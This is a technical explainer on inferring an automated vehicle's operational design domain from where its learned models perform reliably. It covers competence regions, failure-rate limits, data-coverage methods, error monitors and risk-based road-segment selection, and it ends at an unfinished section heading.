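# Inferring an automated vehicle's operating domain from where its learned models perform reliably

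## What an operating domain is, and what it means to infer one

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle for as long as the system is on. Its makers design it for a limited range of conditions, such as motorways in daylight at up to 60 km/h, called its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers usually write the ODD first, then build and test the vehicle to fit it. In the reverse procedure, they measure the conditions under which an existing system's learned models work and define the domain to match. They try this because nobody can tell from a neural network's design which conditions it will handle after training.

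The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires an ADS to be capable of the entire driving task on a sustained basis in a specific ODD. The task includes steering, speed control, watching the surroundings and choosing manoeuvres such as overtaking, but not planning the trip. The same sensors and software can therefore qualify as an ADS on one road but not on another. Manufacturers must describe the ODD when they apply for approval. A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

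### Conditions as points in a space

The EU definition of the ODD follows that of SAE International, an engineering association, almost word for word. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", with limits of environment, geography and time of day among the examples. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that this wording leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, and builds the concept from attributes instead. An attribute is a property of the surroundings or of the vehicle's own operation, together with the values it can take. Shakeri's example has three attributes: road type (motorway, regional or rural), presence of a pedestrian (true or false) and speed (a number). Each combination of values, such as a rural road without pedestrians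 at 45 km/h, is a point in the attribute space, and an ODD is a region of that space. The ODD in Shakeri's example contains the motorways without pedestrians at speeds below 60 km/h.

Even in this toy case, the region is hard to define exactly. Shakeri defines the domain first in English, as motorways that prohibit pedestrians, and then in symbols, as motorways where the pedestrian attribute is false. If a driver walks away from a broken-down car on the motorway, the road still meets the English definition, because it prohibits pedestrians, but it no longer meets the symbolic one, because a pedestrian is present.

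Attribute values depend on place and time, so a vehicle can leave its ODD while staying on the same road when rain starts or night falls. An ODD is also specific to one vehicle. Standard vocabularies such as ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles*, supply attributes for describing any vehicle's surroundings, but Shakeri points out that every change to the sensors or the design alters the ODD.

BSI (2023), the British standards body, uses the term target operational domain for the real-world conditions that a system may experience in deployment, and notes that some of these may lie outside the ODD. For example, an operator who chooses the town where a vehicle drives still can't control the weather there. Deployment conditions also have frequencies, which a region of conditions alone does not specify. Fog may be present for one driving hour in a thousand in one city and one in twenty in another, so a mistake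 about fog matters fifty times as much in the second city.

### Specifying first

Experts usually specify the ODD early in development, drawing on their own knowledge and on standards. Engineers use the specification to decide which data to collect and label, then train the models on those data and test the result inside the domain. This order is useful because the experts commit to a domain before seeing any results, and the tests can show that it is wrong.

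Learned perception makes the first step of this order harder. If a radar has a known range, an engineer can work out the highest speed at which the car can still stop in time. But no engineer writes the rule by which a trained network recognises a cyclist in drizzle. The network learns that ability, if it has it, from its training images, and the ability may reach beyond those images or fall short of them. In *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, Weyns and Andersson (2023) note that learning systems in general make predictions about things outside their training set, and that it may not be feasible to guarantee the precision of those predictions. They nonetheless hold that every piece of software has an ODD, whether or not anyone has defined it, which would mean that a trained network has one to measure.

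*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difficulty of defining operating conditions to the way they combine. Experts can often name a sensible range for each attribute alone, but it is almost impossible to define beforehand how the attributes constrain one another when that depends on something as complex as weather.

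Practitioners at five companies also had difficulty specifying requirements up front, according to 19 interviews in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023). Interviewees in *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) saw a data specification as a logical prerequisite for choosing data, but they were often unsure what it should contain, and a team might have to work that out by iteration. So teams already depart somewhat from the textbook order in practice. If a team specifies an ODD, collects data, trains a model and then discovers failures in low sun, it can collect more images of low sun, or it can use the test results to change the ODD so that it excludes low sun.

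### Inferring first

Cho (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) framework for driver-automation integrated systems*, found no clear standard or systematic process for evaluating a driving system to determine its ODD, and proposed a process. The engineer identifies the conditions that matter to the system, treats each as a dimension of a space, and looks for the boundary around the combinations whose risk is acceptable. Cho tried the method on a simple forward collision avoidance system.

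The idea has a compact formal statement. Let x be a point in the attribute space, and let p(x) be the failure probability there: the chance that the model or the vehicle violates a stated requirement under condition x. The statement needs a unit, because a failure probability of 0.001 means one thing per camera image and quite another per trip. Choose a limit t. The competence region is the set

C = {x : p(x) ≤ t}

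and its edge, where p(x) crosses t, is the performance boundary. Nobody observes p(x) directly. Tests yield successes and failures at a finite number of points, and from these engineers compute an estimate of C. That estimate, Ĉ, is the inferred domain. Cho's boundary limits risk, which in its usual sense also counts how much harm a failure does. In the notation above, that would mean a stricter t at 100 km/h than in a car park.

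The estimate can err in two directions. A false inclusion is a condition in Ĉ but not in C, where the system is unreliable. A false exclusion is a condition that the system handles reliably but that Ĉ leaves out. Suppose a vehicle is reliable up to 60 km/h on dry roads but only up to 30 km/h in heavy rain. A specification that gives each attribute an independent range cannot express this. "Dry or heavy rain, up to 60 km/h" falsely includes fast driving in heavy rain. "Dry or heavy rain, up to 30 km/h" falsely excludes fast driving on dry roads, and "dry only, up to 60 km/h" falsely excludes slow driving in heavy rain. Measurement can find how the speed limit depends on rain, provided that the tests include high speeds in heavy rain.

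A false inclusion puts people at risk, while a false exclusion keeps a vehicle from driving in conditions it can handle. The figure for either error means little alone, because a domain has no false inclusions if it admits no conditions and no false exclusions if it admits all of them.

The competence region also differs from the ODD in a way that no amount of testing can remove, because the standard definition of an ODD concerns what a system's makers designed it to do, whereas the competence region concerns what the system does. An inferred domain becomes an ODD only when a manufacturer adopts it and takes responsibility for it. A critic can then ask what a good test score inside the domain proves, since test scores were used to define the domain.

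Engineers must first decide which models' failures to count, which conditions to record and how to apply the limit. Each decision can move the domain's boundary even if the vehicle stays the same.

### One model or the whole vehicle

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes a scheme in which aviation engineers allocate the whole product's operating domain down through the layers of its design, so that each layer, including a machine-learning subsystem, has its own operational design domain (ODD).

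The region for a model and the region for the vehicle around it can differ a good deal. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the two using three publicly available networks that turn a front-camera image into a steering angle. In offline tests, they fed a network a fixed sequence of images and measured the error in its steering angles. In online tests, the network steered a simulated car, so each command changed what the camera saw next. The experiments covered more than 700 scenarios and took around 350 hours of simulation.

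Large offline errors always led to severe safety violations online, but many online violations occurred without any large offline prediction error, because small errors accumulate once a car acts on them. A region drawn from offline errors would therefore have falsely included conditions where the network made no large errors but the car drove unsafely. Ul Haq and colleagues then searched for conditions under which the offline test could replace the online one, and found none where the two results agreed with a probability above 71%.

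Those networks steered alone. A vehicle that also carries radar or lidar can handle conditions in which its camera model fails. For example, the camera model may miss a pedestrian, but the radar detects the pedestrian and the vehicle brakes. A region drawn for the camera model would exclude such conditions. A claim about the vehicle therefore requires tests of the vehicle, although tests of the model are cheaper and show more directly what to repair.

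### Attributes that nobody recorded

The value of p(x) depends on what x contains. Let z stand for everything that affects the system but that nobody recorded. Then

p(x) = Σ P(z | x) · p(x, z)

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. In words, p(x) is an average over the unrecorded conditions, weighted by how often each of them accompanied x in the tests.

Suppose a team records whether it is raining during tests, but not whether it is day or night. In rain, its vehicle fails with probability 0.0001 by day and 0.005 by night. If 90% of the rainy tests took place by day, the measured failure probability for rain is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00059. This is below a limit of 0.001, so the team includes rain in the domain. A delivery company then runs the same vehicle in the same rain, but half by day and half by night. The failure probability in rain is now 0.00255, about two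 and a half times the limit. The team's measurement was correct for its tests, but a larger share of the company's driving in rain is at night.

Recording more attributes is the obvious remedy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The simulated scenarios of Ul Haq and colleagues have 32 attributes. If each took only two values, there would be more than four billion combinations, before ruling out the impossible ones. Real recordings cover few of these combinations. The real-world test sets for the steering networks contained only sunny weather, so they give no estimate for rain or snow.

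### A limit at every point or on average

A pointwise limit requires p(x) ≤ t at every point of the domain. An average limit requires only that the failure probability, averaged over the driving that takes place inside the domain, stay at or below t. Suppose 99% of driving has a failure probability of 0.0001 and the remaining 1%, perhaps low sun on a wet road, has 0.01. The average is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199

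or about 0.0002. With an average limit of 0.0003 the whole domain passes, although one condition in it is 100 times worse than the rest and accounts for half of all failures. With a pointwise limit of 0.0003 that condition is out, and the vehicle gives up 1% of its driving. The average limit would in fact tolerate a failure probability of 0.02 in the rare condition.

With an average limit, whether a vehicle passes also depends on how much it drives in each condition. If the bad condition grows from 1% to a little over 2% of driving, the same vehicle fails the same limit. At 10%, the average is about 0.0011, more than three times the limit. An operator can also bring the average down by adding a lot of easy motorway driving, without making the wet road any safer.

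Both kinds of limit are in use, and the wording does not always show which one is meant. *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization* (Müller, Radev and colleagues, 2023) uses "competence region" for the set of inputs whose score for unfamiliarity to a classifier stays below a threshold. It evaluates the region by the classifier's average accuracy inside it, which can hide a group of inputs on which the classifier does poorly. In EU law, "unreasonable risk" is an "overall level of risk" that is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The word "overall" suggests an average, but the reference to comparable situations could allow a comparison situation by situation, and the definition does not settle which is meant.

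A pointwise limit protects people better on the wet road, but it requires far more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a failure probability is no higher than 0.0003, a tester needs about 10,000 independent trials without a failure. For an average limit, 10,000 trials drawn at random from the deployment conditions can be enough. Only about 100 of them would fall in the rare condition, where the expected number of failures is one, and a tester could easily attribute a single failure to bad luck. For a pointwise limit, the tester needs 10,000 trials in each condition, or ten million for a thousand conditions, unless the tester can use results in one condition to draw conclusions about neighbouring ones. Engineers can group conditions into cells, such as heavy rain at 40 to 60 km/h, and apply the limit to each cell. Within a cell, the limit is again an average, over the speeds in the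 range and over any factors that nobody recorded.

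## Regions where data are dense and regions where the model is right

The phrase "data-driven domain" can mean either the conditions that a team's recordings cover or the conditions in which its model is right. The team can map the first with only a list of the conditions in which the vehicle drove, but mapping the second also requires knowing which of the model's outputs were wrong.

The two regions differ because models sometimes fail on inputs like their training data and sometimes succeed on unfamiliar ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested an object detector on everyday photographs from the same collection as its training images, and the detector found only 64.3% of the people in them. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) doubled the brightness of a classifier's test images.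 The classifier was still right on 80.4% of them, compared with 93.7% of the originals. A rule that admits only familiar inputs would accept the photographs with the missed people and reject the brightened images.

Engineers sometimes restrict a model to the region their data cover. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* gives the example of a model for aircraft take-off, specified for altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too few take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to sea level and above. This is sensible, because they cannot test the model where they lack data. But the restriction does not show that the model would fail below sea level, or that it works everywhere above.

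### Drawing a region around recorded conditions

The simplest covered region is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every recorded point. In two dimensions, it looks like a rubber band stretched around pins. Suppose a car has driven only at about 120 km/h on dry roads and at about 40 km/h in heavy rain. The hull also contains 80 km/h in moderate rain, although the car has never driven in those conditions.

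One-class methods can avoid this. They learn a boundary from examples of a single class, here the recorded conditions, and many can fit a region with dents and holes. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center designed such a method for operational design domains. It first merges records that are identical at the resolution of the recording equipment, so a vehicle that waits for an hour at a red light adds one point to the region instead of thousands.

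Each remaining record i then receives a bell-shaped affinity, which equals 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. For a single attribute it is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the recorded value and σᵢ the width of the bell. With several attributes, each has its own width and the squared terms add up in the exponent. The program sets the widths from the data. The widest bells measure √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbouring records, where N is the number of records. For 1,000 records that is about 2.6 gaps, enough to bridge the space between neighbours. A record far from all others gets a much narrower bell, so a single unusual drive admits little beyond itself.

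The affinities combine as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

which is also the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. A condition with an affinity of 0.5 to each of three records has a combined affinity of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Many moderately close records can therefore admit a condition that no single record would.

Engineers can also supply points they know are outside the domain and a cap on the affinity at those points, such as 0.01. The program finds the outside point with the highest affinity, narrows the bell that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats this until the affinity at every outside point is at or below the cap. Christensen and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes. The cap applies only at the supplied points, so the domain can still include an unsafe area that nobody marked.

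The last step is to choose a threshold ζ and admit every condition with α(x) ≥ ζ. The program computes ζ with a conformal procedure, using a calibration set of records kept out of the construction. At most a chosen share of future records from the same source should then fall outside the region. Christensen and colleagues call this share the false-exclusion budget. It counts every excluded record, even where the system was unreliable, so it is not the rate at which a competence region would falsely exclude records.

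On artificial domains with a known shape, the kernel method follows dents much better than the hull. Christensen and colleagues measured overlap as the area shared by the estimated and true regions divided by the total area the two cover together. With 1,000 records from two separate discs, the overlap was 0.855 for the kernel method and 0.488 for the hull. For a banana-shaped domain, it was 0.775 against 0.338. For a ring with a small hole, the hull did slightly better, 0.898 against 0.892. The hull filled in the hole, but the kernel region extended slightly past the true edges.

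The kernel method has less of an advantage over older one-class methods. In a test of how well each method ranks conditions inside the domain above those outside, at least one older method beat it on each of five shapes. Christensen and colleagues wanted the same records to always produce the same region, regardless of their order, and wanted an assessor to be able to analyse that region mathematically. They do not claim better density estimates.

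The number of attributes is a more serious difficulty. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the region for a domain with five attributes included 86% of the points that should have been outside it. Setting thresholds from a calibration set largely fixed this. In tests on three shapes, including the one with five attributes, the region excluded at least 93.6% of outside points. However, driving can involve many more than five attributes.

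### What the aircraft test measured

Christensen and colleagues also tried the method on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For the part that handles vertical separation, they had 622,110 recorded states and a known domain, which earlier research had specified as a range for each parameter. They generated a million test conditions, half spread evenly over slightly widened ranges and half close to recorded states. Of these, 78.9% lay inside the known domain.

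Precision, the share of admitted conditions that belonged to the known domain, was above 0.99 at every threshold. Recall, the share of conditions in the known domain that the region admitted, was only 0.592 at a false-exclusion budget of 10%.

The 10% budget applies to new records from the same source as the old ones, while recall is measured on test conditions from the whole known domain, so a 10% budget need not give 90% recall. The recorded aircraft never visited large parts of that domain, and the region leaves those parts out. Even at the lowest positive threshold, recall was 0.633, so the budget accounts for about 4 of the 41 percentage points of missing recall and the gaps in the records account for the other 37. More records of the same kind would not have helped much, since regions built from only 5,000 of the states also reached a recall of about 0.63 at the lowest threshold.

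The threshold mattered more in the horizontal part of the system, which had 385,925 recorded states. Recall there fell from 0.655 at the lowest threshold to 0.461 at the 10% budget.

Christensen and colleagues also tested a domain with a hole in it. They excluded states with at most 300 feet of vertical separation and at most 8 seconds to the closest approach, then measured what fraction of held-out points from this block each region wrongly admitted. The rate was 0.547 for the convex hull and 0.042 for the kernel method. The kernel method's rate fell to 0.0055 when they supplied points from the block as outside points. In a related run with 20,000 records, the program took 4,389 steps to satisfy the cap but narrowed only 235 of the bells.

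A precision above 0.99 means that the method rarely included conditions outside the ranges that experts had already specified. None of these figures measures how often the collision-avoidance system gave good advice. Christensen and colleagues state that their region reflects where operational data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It therefore includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes harmless ones that are missing from them. They have not evaluated the method on mislabeled records or on operating conditions that differ from those in development.

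A team could try to account for correctness by supplying recorded failures as outside points. But the method treats every condition as either inside or outside, whereas p(x) is a probability. If a vehicle fails once in 1,000 trips in light rain, light rain appears among both the successes and the failures, and the team must resolve the conflict before the program can run. It may be too strict to remove light rain because of one failure, and too lenient to keep another condition because no failure has happened there yet.

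### Unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error

On the road, nobody tells the system whether a pedestrian is really present, so methods that aim at correctness cannot check the model's output directly. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that monitors must therefore look for errors indirectly. A model's own confidence is a poor clue to whether it is right. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it 10,000 pictures of clothing. The network assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit for about 4,000 of them.

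Many researchers use out-of-distribution detection, which tries to identify inputs unlike the training data. Using it to find errors assumes that the detector's score measures unfamiliarity and that unfamiliar inputs are the ones the model gets wrong.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors wrongly treat high uncertainty, or a large distance in the network's internal representation, as unfamiliarity. For instance, a network may be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous image. Using larger models, adding data and combining uncertainty scores with distance scores did not remove the problem.

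Guérin and colleagues dispute the assumption about errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and ask how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. Their classifier's accuracies can be used to calculate this for 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 copies brightened by a factor of three. The classifier is 55.2% accurate on the brightened copies. A perfect detector would reject all of these and accept all the ordinary images. It would stop 448 errors, but also discard 552 correct answers and let through the 63 errors on ordinary images. If only 1% of the images were brightened, it would stop less than 7% of all errors, because nearly all errors would then occur on familiar images.

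They simulated such a detector in 54 scenarios, covering three image collections, two network designs and nine kinds of unfamiliar input per collection. The inputs most favourable to the detector were images of objects the classifier had no label for, so every answer the classifier gave for them was wrong. Even in most of those scenarios, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones.

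Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors, and the ranking depended on whether they measured errors caught or unfamiliar inputs caught. One detector, which draws boxes around the network's internal responses to its training images, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar inputs. A team that chose its monitor by how well it detected unfamiliar inputs could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors. When Guérin and colleagues refitted a simple version of this detector without the training images that the classifier had misclassified, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

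Müller and colleagues obtained more encouraging results when all the test images came from a new source. In one of their 32 tasks, they trained classifiers on photographs, paintings and sketches and tested them on cartoons. For each test image they computed an incompetence score, which should rise as the classifier becomes less accurate. One such score is the distance to the nearest training images in the network's internal representation. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, and compared accuracy on the accepted images with accuracy on all images from the new source. They ran 2,592 experiments, covering every combination of task, nine classifiers and nine scores.

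Accuracy generally fell as the scores rose, but the share of images rejected varied widely. With the nearest-neighbour score, the median gain in accuracy on photographs from wildlife cameras was 32 percentage points. The acceptance rate, the share of images on which the classifier was allowed to act, was only 37%, and accuracy was still 8 points below its level on familiar sources. In the group of tasks that includes the cartoons, the gain was 11 points at an acceptance rate of 66%, and accuracy matched the familiar level. On images of car interiors, the gain was 4 points at an acceptance rate of 28%.

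Müller and colleagues then tried to set the threshold by accuracy. They used familiar data to learn how the chance of an error rises with the score, and accepted only images whose estimated chance was low enough. With one of the better scores, accuracy on the accepted images usually returned to its level on familiar data, but the method accepted few images, and in a few cases accuracy still fell well short. Classifiers trained to handle new sources did no better inside the competence region than an ordinary one.

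These results are compatible with those of Guérin and colleagues. Distance from the training data is informative when inputs vary widely in how unfamiliar they are, as cartoons do for a classifier trained on photographs, but much less informative when all the inputs are familiar. Zimmermann and colleagues found this pattern with a single score, nearest-neighbour distance. They measured the chance that a random image with a missed person scores higher than a random image without one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.543 on familiar photographs and averaged 0.689 over six unusual sets, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather. A vehicle in a well-recorded domain meets mostly familiar inputs, so its operator would learn little about most of the driving from a familiarity score.

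### Learning from the failures themselves

The more direct approach is to label past outputs as right or wrong and train a monitor to predict the label. Zimmermann and colleagues marked a training image as unsafe if the detector had missed any person in it. Their monitor combines the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and learns to make the two match on safe images and differ on unsafe ones.

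*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) made a similar comparison with two driving models. VAD plans a path from camera images, and a plan counted as a failure if it deviated from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human had avoided. LaneSegNet draws a map of the lanes, and a map counted as a failure if the average error in the lanes it had matched was more than half a metre. The table gives the chance that each monitor ranks a random failure above a random success.

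| Failure to predict | Unfamiliarity scores | Monitor trained on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Missed person in a familiar photograph (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 0.525 to 0.543 | 0.929 |
| Bad plan by VAD (Advani and colleagues) | 0.500 to 0.526 | 0.844 from internal features; 0.900 from vehicle state, driving command and planned path |
| Inaccurate lanes from LaneSegNet (Advani and colleagues) | 0.636 to 0.729 | 0.780 from internal features; 0.825 from the predicted lanes |

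The unfamiliarity scores did little better than guessing at identifying missed people and bad plans. They were somewhat useful for lane maps, but monitors trained on failures did better on all three tasks.

The comparison is not entirely fair, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because the trained monitors used labelled failures and the unfamiliarity scores did not. In other experiments, they set each monitor to reject 5% of the safe images and measured the share of people that the detector found in the remaining images. The full monitor raised this share from 64.3% to 84.5%. A monitor with the same labels but only the DINO description reached 69.1%. One that also used the detector's features, but replaced the agreement test with an ordinary classifier, reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from combining labelled failures with information about the particular detector.

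Even with the best of these monitors, the detector still missed more than one person in seven in the accepted photographs. The gain was also smaller in unfamiliar conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%.

*Out-of-model-scope* also has a second meaning, which does not require labelled failures at run time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies the term to an image that does not activate the internal features on which the network's output depends. A monitor would discard the prediction for such an image, even if the image looked normal and the output was confident. This test is more closely tied to the model's workings than a general test of unfamiliarity, but it is still a proxy for correctness, since a network can respond to the right features and still estimate the distance to the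 runway incorrectly.

A monitor's score depends on how failure is defined. A plan that differs from a human driver's may still be safe. When Advani and colleagues instead defined failure as a plan that would pass within a metre of another road user, the score of the monitor with internal features fell to 0.705. These tests were also run offline, on recorded drives.

Advani and colleagues also found that a monitor can score well by recognising a difficult situation. Their monitors scored up to 0.925 at predicting when VAD would end up heading in the wrong direction. Such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, and the driving command alone, which indicates a turn, scored 0.795. Among sharply curved paths, all the monitors performed close to chance. This is a weakness in a monitor that must judge single moments, but it is useful to an engineer defining a domain, because a domain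 can specify curvature. VAD's sideways error exceeded a metre on 24.7% of nearly straight paths and on 52.5% of strongly curved ones.

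## Dividing driving conditions by measured failure rate

VAD's sideways errors on straight and curved paths form a map of failure rates with two cells. Engineers can extend such a map to a whole domain by estimating the failure rate in each cell as k/n, where k is the number of failures in n tests. The cells with a low enough rate make up the inferred domain. The difficult parts are choosing the boundaries between cells and deciding what to conclude from a cell with few tests.

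### Risk by road segment and weather

Companies often pick an operating area for business reasons and then test the vehicle there with a safety driver. In the patent *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain*, Lee, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) object that the company then typically claims the whole area as its ODD, no matter how often the safety driver had to take over. Their method also starts from a proposed area, but it keeps only the combinations of road segment and weather whose risk is below a threshold.

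A survey vehicle first records which types of object occur on each segment and how often. Engineers then estimate how often the ADS fails to react properly to each type. For this, a person drives the route while the ADS processes the sensor data without controlling the vehicle, and simulation or altered recordings supply the missing weather. The risk of a segment in given conditions is

Risk = Σᵢ severityᵢ × exposureᵢ × likelihood of failureᵢ

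where i runs over the object types. Severity is the expected loss from a failure, usually in money. Exposure is how often the vehicle meets the object, and the last factor is the chance that the ADS fails to react properly when it does.

Suppose a failure costs $2 million on average if it involves a pedestrian and $500,000 if it involves a lorry. The vehicle meets a pedestrian on 20% of its passes along a city street and on one in a million passes along a stretch of motorway. It meets a lorry on 10% of city passes and 50% of motorway passes. In clear weather, it fails in one in ten million encounters with either. In heavy rain, it fails in one in a million encounters with pedestrians and one in five million encounters with lorries.

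| Segment and weather | Risk from pedestrians | Risk from lorries | Total per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street, clear | $0.04 | $0.005 | $0.045 |
| City street, heavy rain | $0.40 | $0.01 | $0.41 |
| Motorway, clear | almost 0 | $0.025 | $0.025 |
| Motorway, heavy rain | almost 0 | $0.05 | $0.05 |

With a threshold of $0.10 per pass, the domain includes the motorway in both kinds of weather but the city street only in clear weather.

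Lee and colleagues note that an ADS with weak pedestrian detection could still qualify for divided highways, because pedestrians are rare there. Suppose the ADS in the example fails to react to one pedestrian in 50, whatever the weather. The risk from pedestrians is then $8,000 per pass on the city street, which is 80,000 times the threshold, and $0.04 on the motorway. Even in heavy rain, the motorway's total risk is $0.09, which is below the threshold, so the motorway stays in the domain.

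This result averages over passes with and without a pedestrian. A team could instead treat "motorway with a pedestrian" as its own cell, where the risk would be $40,000 per pass. But excluding that cell would not help much. The operator cannot know in advance that a driver has walked away from a broken-down car, and the vehicle can apply the exclusion only if it detects the pedestrian, which it does badly.

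The motorway's inclusion in the domain also depends on a very small exposure figure. If pedestrians appear on one pass in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the total in heavy rain is $0.45 and the motorway fails. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take about three million passes without a pedestrian. The patent suggests that data collection may run for several days, but it also provides for updating the exposure figures, and with them the ODD, as more data arrive.

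In one version of the method, engineers add up the risks of the segments along each route and keep the routes whose total is below the threshold. Lee and colleagues state that any route between two points in the resulting ODD will also be below the threshold, but a trip can exceed it if the vehicle can join routes together. For example, two routes with a risk of $0.06 each pass a threshold of $0.10, but a trip along both has a risk of $0.12.

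Lee and colleagues describe three ways to test the ADS. Engineers can set separate thresholds for the modules that locate the vehicle, perceive objects and plan a path, set one threshold for the sum of the three risks, or measure the failures of the whole system. Measuring the whole system can capture failures that arise when the modules interact. But the test is still offline if a person drives, and Ul Haq and colleagues found many safety violations in online tests that offline tests had missed.

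### Decision trees with an upper bound in each leaf

Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, a method that uses a camera model's errors to find the conditions that make it fail. The wrapper treats the model as a black box and estimates the chance that the model's current output is wrong. It considers three sources of error: the model's general limitations, poor input such as an image blurred by rain, and use outside the intended scope, such as applying a model for German traffic signs in another country.

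*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains how a decision tree handles errors from poor input. Engineers list factors that might affect the model, such as rain and distance. A program then looks for the split, such as "distance below 15 metres", that best separates correct outputs from wrong ones. It repeats the search within each part, and the final groups are called leaves. Because the program chose the splits to suit its training data, the error rates in those data can be misleading. The engineers therefore count the errors again in a separate calibration set, which should contain each condition about as often as real driving does.

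The wrapper reports an upper bound on each leaf's error rate instead of the rate itself. If a leaf has n independent calibration cases and no errors, the bound u at confidence level c solves

(1 − u)ⁿ = 1 − c

The left side is the probability of seeing no failures in n cases when the true rate is u. At 99.9% confidence, 200 cases without a failure show only that the rate is below u = 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or about 3.4%. One failure among the 200 raises the bound to about 4.5%. To reach a bound of 0.1%, a leaf needs about 6,900 cases without a failure.

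*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied these settings, at least 200 cases per leaf and 99.9% confidence, to traffic-sign recognition. The researchers took 1,307 image series, each recorded as a car approached a sign, and altered the images to imitate nine problems, including rain, darkness and a dirty lens. They drew realistic combinations of these problems from German weather records and street locations. The network misclassified 7.89% of the images. Taking a majority vote over the images seen so far in an approach reduced the error rate to 5.57%.

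The wrapper assigned its lowest bound on the error rate, 0.72%, to 65.9% of cases. A team that required an error rate below 1% could therefore let the network act on about two-thirds of cases, although the network's overall error rate was more than five times as high. An earlier version, which assessed each image separately, assigned its lowest bound to little more than a third of cases, and that bound was more than twice as high.

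However, the better wrapper is less useful for writing an ODD, because its tree also splits on how many of the network's earlier predictions agree with the current vote. A manufacturer can write "no heavy rain" into an ODD, but the vehicle can measure agreement among predictions only once it is approaching the sign.

The bound also assumes that calibration cases are independent. Groß and colleagues calibrated on series of ten images of the same sign and found that errors within a series depend strongly on one another. If all ten images in a series succeed or fail together, 200 images amount to only 20 independent cases, and the bound when no failures are observed is 29% instead of 3.4%. Still, the wrapper did not measurably underestimate the errors on test series with other signs, altered in the same way.

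Even with independent cases, the 99.9% confidence level applies to each leaf separately. With 100 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 10%, and a team that keeps only the leaves that pass will tend to keep those whose measured failure rates were low by chance.

### Abrupt changes at the edge of a leaf

If a tree splits at 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres can receive very different error estimates, although the detector probably does about equally well on both. To find a smoother alternative, Gerber and colleagues simulated a car driving through a town and ran a standard detector, YOLOv3, on images of pedestrians up to 25 metres away. They then compared the plain tree with five softer methods. One averages the results of many trees, and the other four use trees in which a case near a split counts partly towards both sides.

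All five gave smoother estimates than the plain tree but underestimated error probabilities much more. Gerber and colleagues measured the mean squared error from estimates that were too low. It was 0.0000007 for the plain tree, 0.059 for the average of many trees, and between 0.076 and 0.108 for the other four methods. Underestimating every error probability by about 24 percentage points would give a value of 0.059. The average of many trees had a slightly better overall accuracy score than the plain tree, but underestimates are the more dangerous kind of mistake in a safety system.

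Averaging within a leaf does more harm to an inferred domain than an abrupt edge, which is not a problem in itself because every domain has to end somewhere. Suppose a leaf covers distances from 5 to 15 metres, and the error rate rises steadily with distance from 0.2% to 1.8%. If the cases are spread evenly, the leaf's average is 1%, so with enough data the leaf is accepted under a limit of 1.2%. But the error rate is above that limit beyond 11.25 metres, so more than a third of the leaf is a false inclusion.

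Trees also split on one attribute at a time, so when the safe speed falls gradually with rain, they can only approximate it in steps. Each extra step leaves fewer calibration cases per leaf. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) similarly argues, about a tree method that car makers use to plan tests, that an ODD calls for more general concepts than tree-like structures.

### Readable rules from fuzzy clusters

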